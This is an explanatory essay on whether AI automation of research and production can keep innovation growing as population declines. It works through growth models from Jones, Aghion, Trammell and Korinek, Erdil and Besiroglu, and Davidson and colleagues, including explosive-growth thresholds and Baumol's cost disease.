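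T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves every two generations, or 60 years, and the decline yields about 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Hanson adds the 30 years that might pass before the peak, for a total of about 73 years' worth. The total is 92 years with 1.68 children per woman and 58 with 1.05. After that, innovation would almost stop until births recovered, possibly for centuries.

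A peak in 30 years matches the forecast of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. Using the UN's date would lengthen the 73 years to about 100. Jones's ceilings equal 46 to 65 years of further growth at the starting rate of 1%, not far from Hanson's 43. But both estimates assume that innovation shrinks along with the population, so they are not independent.

Hanson thinks the economy could keep growing if people made "cheap-enough human-level AI" before the population fell too far, because machines could then replace the missing people. The AI would have to be cheap as well as capable, since a machine that does research as well as a scientist but costs more would add very few researchers. Hanson expects that this will be hard to do in time, and that policies to slow AI will make it harder.

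### Why a better tool is not enough

Suppose that AI falls short of Hanson's condition and only makes each researcher B times as productive. The ideas production function becomes

idea growth = δ × (B × R)^λ × A^(−β)

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1 again, and the number of researchers growing by 4% a year, ideas grow by 1.3% a year. Suppose B then jumps from 1 to 10 overnight.

| Time after the jump | Idea growth per year |
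|---|---|
| At once | 12.9% |
| 3 years | 6.4% |
| 10 years | 3.3% |
| 25 years | 1.9% |
| 50 years | 1.5% |
| Long run | 1.3% |

Growth rises tenfold, but the new ideas use up the easier discoveries and growth falls back to its earlier rate. The stock of ideas ends up 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, times as large as it would have been without AI. This is a very large one-time gain, equivalent to getting 58 years of ordinary progress early.

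A tool like this also raises the ceiling for a shrinking population but does not remove it. In Jones's example where β is 3, a tenfold gain in productivity raises the ceiling from 1.6 to 3.1 times the present stock.

The result changes if B keeps growing. Ideas then settle at a growth rate of

idea growth = (λ/β) × (growth of B + growth of the number of researchers)

If B rises by 5% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1%, ideas grow by 1.3% a year while both trends last. In the long run, whether AI's help keeps increasing therefore matters more than how much it helps at any one moment. But if people make those improvements, a shortage of people slows them too.

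### Three models of AI as a tool

Almeida and colleagues compare three ways AI could help researchers. Their results depend heavily on whether the number of researchers rises or falls.

| What AI does | Researchers increase | Number stays constant | Researchers decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out dead ends | Growth rises without limit | Steady growth, in proportion to AI's own growth | Growth collapses in the end |
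| Multiplies researchers' output, and benefits from their other ideas | Steady growth | Growth fades to zero | Negative growth, by the paper's calculation |
| Makes old ideas easier to use | Steady growth, or explosive growth if there is enough AI | Growth fades to zero, unless there is enough AI | Negative growth, by the paper's calculation |

If AI rules out dead ends, each extra researcher adds more, so λ rises as AI improves. A falling number of researchers still leads to collapse, but only in the very distant future. If the number of researchers started at 20 million and fell by 1% a year while AI improved by 5% a year, the equation implies that their combined research power would rise for about 800 years. This model also takes AI's progress as given, so it leaves out the people who make that progress.

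The model in which AI multiplies researchers' output fills this gap with a pair of equations:

idea growth = (AI × R)^0.8 × A^(−3.1)

AI growth = (A × R)^0.8 × AI^(−0.4)

Each stock of ideas helps researchers add to the other. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ordinary ideas eventually grow by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. Without AI, ordinary ideas would grow by only 0.26%, so AI makes the effect of population growth about six times as large. When the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, Almeida and colleagues calculate growth rates of −1.6% and −5.2%. These negative rates can't be right, because the right-hand side of each equation is always positive. In these equations, researchers may find fewer new ideas but never lose old ones, so the stock of ideas would level off, as in Jones's model.

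Growth in this model settles down only if the product of the two β values exceeds the product of the two λ values. Here it does, with 1.24 (3.1 × 0.4) for β and 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) for λ. In one scenario, Almeida and colleagues change AI's β to −0.4, so that each advance in AI makes the next one easier. If AI is already improving by more than 2% a year, growth then accelerates without limit, even while the number of researchers falls by 1% a year.

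A much smaller change also overturns the result. Almeida and colleagues base AI's β of 0.4 on an estimate for computer chips, but Jones uses 0.2 for chips. With 0.2 the first product is 0.62, just below 0.64, and growth would speed up forever, though very slowly at first, if the number of researchers were rising. So the conclusion that AI cannot break the link to population depends on a value of β that nobody has measured for AI itself.

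If AI makes old ideas easier to use, the benefit depends on how much AI there is relative to other ideas. Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI does not cause explosive growth by itself. When they run this model with US population projections, long-run growth falls from about 15% a year at the start of the simulation to nearly −3% at the end of the century. A drop this large probably reflects the model's assumed exponents more than the US economy.

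Growth may also take a very long time to reach its long-run rate. When Almeida and colleagues use the pair of equations to calculate only the rates at which US growth would eventually settle, the rate for ordinary ideas falls from 0.8% a year to about −0.1% by the end of the century. When they follow the same equations year by year from present levels, the stocks of ordinary ideas and AI both grow very fast for around ten years and then slow down. At the end of the century, ordinary ideas are still growing by 2.6% a year, well above the average US TFP growth of about 1.5% since the 1930s, and AI is growing by 9.0%. AI could therefore let innovation grow much faster than population for several generations, even in a model that ties innovation to population.

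Almeida and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that a growth explosion was not imminent. They treated AI that can do everything a person can as science fiction and noted that AI had not yet made a fundamental contribution to theory. The second point is out of date, because AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

### Business as usual

The historical argument is that US income has grown at a steady 2% a year through earlier technological changes, and AI may not alter that. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes a "business as usual" scenario in which AI does what electricity, engines and computers did. Each of them changed the economy enormously, but none raised the growth rate above 2%. They may have kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find. In this scenario, AI would do the same, and growth would stay at about 2%.

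Some of those earlier tools automated part of research itself. Almeida and colleagues quote Jones's list of them: microscopes, computers, DNA sequencers and the internet. Each raised B, in some tasks by a factor of thousands, but growth didn't accelerate. Anyone who expects AI to accelerate growth therefore has to explain why it would differ from these tools.

The usual answer is that earlier tools never did the researcher's whole job. A microscope needs someone to look through it, and a sequencer reads DNA but does not choose the sample or interpret the result. Because people still had to do part of every project, a laboratory could not expand its research much just by buying more instruments. Better tools raised B, but R still consisted only of people. A machine that did the whole job would add to R and restart the loop between output and ideas. A century and a half of better instruments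 therefore provides good evidence about B but very little about machines that add to R.

In a 2022 essay quoted by Almeida and colleagues, Jones called AI that could replace all human labour "quite far-fetched". By 2026 Jones thought it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would accelerate economic growth.

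## The case that machine researchers remove the limit

Machines that did research would bring back the old loop, because extra output can buy more machines even where it does not lead to more people. It would speed up only if the researchers multiplied faster than ideas got harder to find. Clancy illustrates this with a staircase in *What if we could automate invention?* Each step multiplies civilisation's energy use by ten and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the step before. If the inventors are people and their number doubles every century, each step takes a century. If the inventors are robots and their number grows tenfold with each step, each step takes a fifth as long as the last: 100 years, 20 years, four years, and then less than one. If the number of robots only quadrupled with each step, each would take half as long as the last. If it less than doubled, progress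 would slow down, even though robots did all the inventing.

### Good's self-improving machine

The mathematician Irving John Good described a smaller loop, in which machines improve themselves without waiting for the rest of the economy. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" result.

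Good gave a reason to expect ever better machines, but each improvement might take longer than the last. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduce the question to a single exponent. Let A stand for how good the machine's design is. If the machine does its own research on a fixed set of computers, research effort rises in proportion to A, and the ideas production function becomes

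idea growth = δ × A^(λ−β)

An explosion requires λ to exceed β. If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes one year, the next doublings go as follows.

| β | Time for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | Every later doubling fits within 3.4 years of the start |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | Growth slows for ever but never stops |

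Steady growth requires β to be exactly 1, and there is no particular reason it should be. Davidson found the same problem in most theories of innovation, which produce steady growth only when some exponent has one precise value. This is part of why he doubts that the steady growth of the past 150 years will last.

Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that people must learn more and more before they can add anything, but a machine might absorb far more of what is already known. The other is that the easiest discoveries come first. This would clearly apply to machines too, because being better at research doesn't increase the number of discoveries left to make.

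Even if machine intelligence did explode, economic output might not. Aghion and colleagues divide work into thinking and physical tasks. If physical tasks are essential, even unlimited thinking would raise output only modestly by itself. Output would explode only if the machines also made physical work more productive without limit, which natural laws may prevent.

### When machines do part of the research

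Good's machine does all of its own research, but automation usually happens one task at a time. Aghion and colleagues treat research as many tasks, such as reading earlier work, running experiments and analysing data, and ask what happens when machines take over some of them. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

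If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is above 1, growth can explode without any further automation, because enough machine work makes up for any amount of missing human work. Aghion and colleagues set this case aside because it implies that human researchers are already unnecessary. If σ is exactly 1, automating more tasks raises the growth rate permanently. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on values below 1, where the work that only people can do limits total output.

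Suppose that σ is below 1 and machines take over a share f of research tasks once. The researchers who used to do those tasks move to the others. However plentiful the machines become, effective research effort rises by a factor of at most

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

With f at 90% and σ at 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold increase. If β is 3.1, the estimate for the whole US economy, the stock of ideas ends up about 4.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to its old rate.

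The result changes if automation never stops. Suppose that every year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. With λ = 1, idea growth settles at

idea growth = (θ/(1 − σ) + growth of the number of researchers) ÷ β

A constant number of researchers could then keep ideas growing forever, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If θ is 2.3% a year, σ is 0.5 and β is 3.1, a constant number of researchers makes ideas grow by 1.5% a year, about the average rate of US TFP growth since the 1930s. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, ideas would still grow by nearly 1.2% a year.

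Innovation could therefore outgrow population for as long as automation continued, without an explosion. Clancy considers the extreme case where no task can make up for another. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year and population grows by 0.7%, the number of people available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year, and civilisation climbs a step every 23 years. The pace depends on how fast automation advances, so it is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. At this rate, machines would take a century to reach 90%.

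Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when machines took over one research task after another but growth did not speed up. The fit is weak evidence, though, because nobody has measured θ, and the effects of a small θ are hard to distinguish from automation having no effect.

### Automating production, research or both

Once machines do every task, their effect on growth depends on whether they work in production or research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that automating production is the surer way to faster growth. The effects of automating research alone are less certain and range from a small gain to explosive growth.

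If machines can do all the work of making goods, they can also make more machines. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and growth no longer needs any new ideas:

output growth = idea growth + s × A − wear

Suppose an economy reinvests 30% of its output, a machine produces 40% of its own cost each year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Suppose also that new ideas raise what a machine produces by 1% a year. Output then grows by 8% a year. After 70 years, a machine produces 80% of its cost each year, and output grows by 20% a year. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is always finite. In a Type II explosion, the equations give infinite output at a definite date.

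Natural resources weaken this result but do not remove it. Trammell and Korinek note that resources receive less than 5% of income. At a 5% share, each percentage point of idea growth would support 20 points of output growth after full automation. Today it supports about 1.5 points, because machines and buildings receive about a third of income. Growth after full automation would therefore be very fast but steady.

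This does not require cheap robots. If robots never improved but wages kept rising, people would eventually cost more than the robots that could replace them, and firms would start building robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, even if today's data show no sign of it. Their conclusion assumes that wages keep rising until then, which is not guaranteed if the population is shrinking.

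Suppose that machines do all the research but people are still essential in production. Output is proportional to A multiplied by the number of workers, and the stock of machines grows with output. Putting this into the ideas production function gives the same condition as for Good's machine: growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ/β at about one-third, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth does not accelerate, and idea growth still depends on population growth. Complete automation of research would raise long-run idea growth only from a third of the population growth rate to a half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grew by 1%.

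This modest result leaves out a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips existing in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That roughly matches UNESCO's count of human researchers, but is only half the 20 million people that Planned Obsolescence counts in research and development. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If total research effort rose that fast, ideas would grow by about 30% a year with β at 3.1. Spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2% of US output, so the surge could last for some time before the resources to build more chips ran out. It might also produce robots that automate production, and Trammell and Korinek think the faster growth could then become permanent.

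In some theories, β may be zero and idea growth may have a ceiling, because experiments must follow one another and extra researchers cannot speed up the sequence. Growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers has risen, which is consistent with both a ceiling and ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues measured only the ratio λ/β, which cannot distinguish between these explanations. If there is a ceiling, automated research could at most bring growth up to it, though machines might raise the ceiling itself because they can share what they learn much faster than people can.

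Another theory is that AI could slow growth by making inventions less profitable. A company that invents a better product earns extra money only until a rival invents a better one. If AI made inventions follow each other almost instantly, no company would earn enough to pay for the research that still needed people. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. Governments could pay for the research that needs people instead, so this seems a weaker barrier than a limit on the speed of research.

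When machines do both kinds of work, the two loops strengthen each other. Let α be the share of production that machines account for. (In the farming equation, α was labour's exponent.) As in Roodman's calculation, a 1% improvement in ideas eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α)%. If machines also do a share f of research, growth becomes hyperbolic when

f/(1 − α) > β

In the formula, λ is 1 and σ is exactly 1. If β is 3.1 and machines do all of the research, α must exceed 0.68. α is now between a third and 0.4, so machines would have to take over about half of the work that people now do in production. If machines did half of the research, α would have to exceed 0.84.

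Growth can therefore explode before machines do everything. Aghion and colleagues published a proof of this in 2019, but it contained an error, which Jones has marked on the copy on his website. The result still holds, because Trammell supplied a correct proof and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later found another.

### Three routes to 30% growth

A growth rate that rises without limit might still take centuries to become high. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could push annual growth in world output above 30%, and find three ways it might.

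Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest argument combines AI workers with new ideas. If AI can do every job, someone could copy a factory together with its whole workforce and double its output. Better ideas would raise output further, so doubling all the inputs would more than double output. The copying does not have to work perfectly, because growth accelerates if output rises by at least 0.68% for each 1% increase in machines and AI workers, the same threshold as above. Their confidence in this argument is about right. The theory explains the long acceleration and the later slowdown fairly well, but some historians credit institutions more than ideas, and if they are right, more workers might not bring an explosion.

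Another route needs no new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. Suppose labour receives 70% of income and AI workers can replace people one for one. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that the economy reinvests. Erdil and Besiroglu take 10^15 calculations a second as the best guess for what a human brain does, which cost about $15,000 a year at the chip prices of the time. Reinvesting 20% of output would be enough, and rich countries have often done that.

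This figure depends heavily on how many calculations the brain is estimated to do. If it does ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces. But chip prices have halved about every 2.5 years, and after ten years at that pace even the more expensive worker would need an investment rate of only 14%. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause, and the cost of robot bodies. A spot-welding robot alone cost about $100,000 in 2015. If 30% of the machines and chips wore out each year, the necessary investment rate would double to about 40%.

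Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise a deeper doubt about this route. If the population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many customers for the same goods. AI workers are not customers, so all the extra output must go to the same number of people, who would want better goods and not just more of the old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people could consume far more without any new technology, since raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times.

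The remaining route is a one-off jump in output. If machines do 90% of all tasks in the economy, and can do so much of this work that only the other 10% limit output, then with σ at 0.5 output rises a hundredfold, by the same formula that gave the limit for partly automated research. That rise averages more than 30% a year only if it happens within about seventeen years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments because it assumes almost unlimited machine work. By their estimate, all the computers in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, which is far too few.

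Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson was more cautious in 2021. He gave sufficiently advanced AI a more than 30% chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth a more than one-in-three chance if it did, for an overall chance of more than 10%. These estimates come from judgements about what the models leave out, not from the models themselves.

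### What happens when investors choose

Most of these models assume that the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output and that automation happens at a set time. Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, built a model called GATE in which investors decide how much to spend on chips and AI research based on the returns they expect from automation. GATE also includes weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly. Its default σ is about 0.6, so the work that AI cannot yet do limits how much the automated work can raise output.

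Growth in the GATE model speeds up long before AI can do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, but passes 30% a year only when AI can do 50 to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to the model: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With these frictions, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation.

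The model's other results are hard to believe. Its best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output, and it predicted growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called that forecast extremely unlikely to be correct. The frictions lowered the 2025 investment only to about 15% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since people earn about $50 trillion a year from work that AI might do. But the gap is so large that the model probably omits something real investors consider, such as regulation, the cost of robots, or the time companies need to adopt new technology.

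GATE therefore provides little evidence about dates. It does show that growth can surge before full automation, even with weak links in the model, though only with very large investment. It may understate growth because its TFP does not grow, so the only new ideas in it are improvements to chips and AI.

### One condition for the whole economy

The condition f/(1 − α) > β uses one β for every kind of research. Yet computer chips have improved much faster than the rest of the economy for each unit of research effort, and chips are what AI researchers run on. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model in which research on software, chips and everything else each has its own β. They call growth "explosive" when it is super-exponential, whatever its rate, and find that it is if

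f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the automated share of one activity: f_Y for producing goods and services, f_S for software research, f_H for chip research and f_A for all other research. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in one kind of research, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

If AI labour, meaning the total work that AI can do, rises by 1%, the extra work has effects throughout the economy, and some of them produce more AI labour. Growth accelerates if this further increase is more than 1%, because each round is then larger than the last.

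- **Production.** AI does a share f_Y of the work that used to be human. The 1% gain eventually raises output by f_Y%, which pays for f_Y% more chips. Labour receives only part of income, which makes the first effect on output smaller, but the extra machinery that higher output pays for makes up exactly for this.
- **Software.** A 1% gain in AI labour raises software research effort by f_S%, and software eventually becomes f_S/β_S% better. Better software gets more work out of the same chips.
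- **Chips.** In the same way, chips eventually do f_H/β_H% more work for the same money.
- **Other research.** Technology in the rest of the economy improves by f_A/β_A%. Extra machinery makes the eventual gain in output 1/(1 − α) times as large. The economy spends part of it on chips.

Davidson and colleagues use estimates from past research to set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research. They set labour's share at about 0.6.

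| Activity | Return from full automation | Automated share that crosses the line alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | reaches the line at 100% but does not cross it |
| Software research | 1 | reaches the line at 100% but does not cross it |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.54 | impossible |

The four returns add up to about 7.54. If every activity has the same automated share, growth becomes explosive when that share exceeds 1 ÷ 7.54, or about 13%. Growth would also become explosive if machines did a fifth of chip research and people did everything else.

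The result for other research agrees with Trammell and Korinek, who found that automating research in general would not set off an explosion while production still needed people. The new condition gives a much lower threshold because it includes chips. Doubling research effort eventually makes chips 32 times as productive when β is 0.2, but makes other technology only 1.25 times as productive when β is 3.1.

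Chips supply two-thirds of the total return, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on the β for chips. With a β of 0.4, the value Almeida and colleagues used, the threshold rises to 20%. It is 28% with a β of 1, the same as for software, and 39% without any automation of chip research. The loop between AI and the economy still holds in all of these cases, but its threshold could easily be twice as high as Davidson and colleagues calculate.

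Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a general audience, that automating a task in chip research has ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. Their formula gives five times. Automating a task in chip research has about nine times the effect of automating one in research outside computing, so they may have confused the two comparisons.

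Below the threshold, automation still raises growth, and each further step raises it by more than the last. Suppose 5% of every activity is automated. Each 1% gain in AI labour then leads to a further gain of about 0.38%, which leads to another 0.14%, and so on, for a total of 1.6%. With 10% automated, the total is about 4%, and with 12% it is more than 10%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth. In this model, progress from 8% to 13% therefore matters far more than progress from zero to 5%, so slow early effects would not be evidence against a later explosion.

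Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case that resembles the plans of AI companies, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in every other activity. With the values above, the returns add up to 1.33, of which software provides 1 and chip research 0.25. The simulation, which they matched to recent trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years. Neither kind of automation would be enough alone, because fully automating software research only reaches the threshold of 1, and automating 5% of every activity gives a return of 0.38.

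Korinek, one of the four economists, worked on the model at the University of Virginia. He now leads research on the economics of advanced AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a stake in the answer.

### What a singularity means in these models

In a Type II explosion, the equations give infinite output at a particular date, called the singularity. Nobody in this literature expects output to become infinite. Davidson thinks every model applies only within a certain range, and that these models would stop applying well before the singularity, for instance when the economy reached physical limits. They could still be right about the years up to that point.

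On a curve like von Foerster's, output grows at about 17% a year six years before the singularity. It doubles in the first three years and again in the next year and a half. Most of the growth comes in the last few months, when the curve is least believable. The curve could be useful for forecasting that growth will pass 30% a year within two or three years, but not for forecasting what happens in the sixth year.

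The six years in the simulation are also counted from the moment when AI does all software research, so they don't predict when that will happen. Crossing the threshold would not by itself make an explosion imminent, either. Davidson and colleagues note that if the returns add up to only slightly more than 1, many decades could pass before growth became dramatic. Von Foerster's date in 2026 was a singularity of the same kind, but population left that curve more than thirty years before then because the relationship behind it had changed. The loop between AI and output could also change if, for example, chip research became much harder.

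The result depends on the assumption that no task is an unavoidable bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues set σ at exactly 1, which means that enough of the work AI can do will always make up for a shortage of the work only people can do. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and the amount of AI work rises a millionfold while human work stays the same. With σ at 1, output rises about sixfold and would keep rising as long as AI work did. With σ at 0.5, no amount of AI work could raise output by more than 32%. In that case, explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over new tasks, and Davidson and colleagues find that it is still possible if AI does so fast enough.

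## The case that the slowest tasks hold growth back

The low thresholds for explosive growth depend on setting σ at 1, but many economists think it is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. If they are right, economic growth could depend on population growth for much longer.

### Two tasks, one of them slow

Building a house takes design and construction. Suppose that each accounts for half of the cost, and that software makes design ten times as plentiful while construction stays the same. If every house needed exactly one design, the extra designs would be useless. In practice a better design saves some construction work, so output rises a little. With σ at 0.5 and everything starting at a level of 1,

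output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ design + ½ ÷ construction)

Ten times as much design gives 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8 times as much housing. Unlimited design gives only twice as much.

| σ | Output with ten times the design | Output with unlimited design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times |

At low values of σ, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, and anything after that is almost worthless.

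Construction is the weak link in this example. Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. As Conversable Economist puts it, a car may contain parts that could withstand 300 miles an hour, but the other parts limit its speed.

### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also shift spending from what becomes cheap to what stays scarce. Before the software arrived, design was half the cost of a house. With ten times as much design and σ at 0.5, its share falls to 9%. With σ at 0.3, it falls below half a percent. This shift is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, whose best-known example was live music. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere,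 so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods.

Baumol's cost disease slows growth because the economy's growth rate is an average of the growth rates of its tasks, weighted by spending. Suppose design improves by 10% a year and construction by 0.5%, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Output grows by about 5% a year at first, by 1.4% after 25 years and by 0.6% after 50. Design is still improving by 10% a year by then, but hardly any spending goes to it.

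Computers fit this pattern. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers has fallen to 3.0%, after rising from 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

Workers can gain from the same effect. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and machines that do most of a job can raise the value of the rest. Workers lose this benefit when a machine does the whole job, as Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

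### What automation has added since 1950

One way around the cost disease is to automate the slow tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much this has mattered in the United States. They caution in their March draft that its numbers may change, and some already have.

In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. It switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If a machine costs as much as a worker today and improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster, it will cost half as much as the worker in twenty years. This leads to the equation

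TFP growth = growth from people and everything else + capital's share × machines' lead

where capital's share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings, and machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

The −0.1% is the difference between two growth rates. The efficiency of labour, which is output per hour adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. But when machines take over some tasks, workers move to the remaining ones and more work gets done on each. This alone raises the efficiency of labour by θ/(1 − σ) a year, where θ is again the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With θ at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4%, so none of the 2.3% is left to attribute to people getting better at their tasks.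 This is less odd than it sounds, because the official TFP figures already exclude the gains from schooling. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

Strictly, the −0.1% is an upper limit and the 3.6 points is a lower limit. Both limits depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, which says that things people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, are often hard for them.

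They also ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The cost disease would have shrunk capital's share of income from 42% to almost zero, so better machines would have added little to growth. Most TFP growth since 1950 therefore came from machines taking over new tasks.

### A language model's estimate of automation

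All of this depends on θ, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

The tool first listed the important tasks in an industry (100 in the printed instructions). Each had to be something people could do and had to exist both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers. By this method, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell by 1.7% a year, from 67% to 19%. People still receive 58% of business income for that 19% of the tasks because of the cost disease.

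In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in the results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The model's instructions for the car industry include considering how many farms have automated a task, presumably a leftover from the version for agriculture. A more serious problem is that the list leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. If people do most of the newer work, the true θ is lower.

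If θ is half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people in rate of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and turns negative in the software industry. The private business data would then no longer support the central finding that machines improve much faster than people. The estimate of automation's contribution to TFP growth has also changed between versions, from "essentially all" in January to 87% in March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that the two economists gave in February, puts it at around half.

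### What unlimited machine work would add today

The accounting looks backwards, but the same equations can show how much a sudden leap in AI would add. Suppose machines do one group of tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes. If that group now receives a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would give GDP a one-time increase of about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the increase would be less than 1%.

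Jones and Tonetti then consider all work a person could do remotely on a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that goes to such work, so unlimited AI would cover a third of GDP.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (33% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +240% |

The draft gives 18% for the case calculated here as 19%, and the difference is due to rounding. Conversable Economist reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

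The 19% gain from making a third of the economy free is surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves the people who used to do the cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, labour there would double, and the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so 19% is a reasonable estimate of the first effect but too low for the long run.

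Even a small share of tasks left to people can severely limit output. If machines did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, output would rise to 3.6 times its original level and then stop growing.

### The equation on which the question turns

Lasting growth depends on whether machines keep taking over tasks, which one-off gains don't show. To study this, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and ideas get harder to find (β = 3, λ = 1). A 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. As machines become more productive relative to people, firms give them more tasks in both research and production.

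In the main version, machines can in time do any given task, but some human work always remains. The long-run growth of income per person is then

growth of income per person = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the total feedback from output to ideas and back to output. If the population grows by 1%, output grows by 1% and pays for 1% more research. The ideas from that research eventually raise income per person by Φ%. Output is now Φ% higher again, which pays for more research, and the next round adds Φ²%. When Φ is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to Φ ÷ (1 − Φ).

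| Φ | Long-run growth if population grows by 1% a year | If population is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | none |
| 0.9 | 9% | none |
| 0.95 | 19% | none |
| above 1 | accelerates without limit | accelerates without limit |

If Φ is below 1, innovation still depends on population growth, though it may grow many times faster than the population. The last column matters most because the world's population is likely to peak this century. If Φ is 0.95, growth would eventually fade after the peak, but only over centuries. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates even if population growth adds no more researchers.

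Φ itself is

Φ = (λ/β) × (h + m × α/(1 − α))

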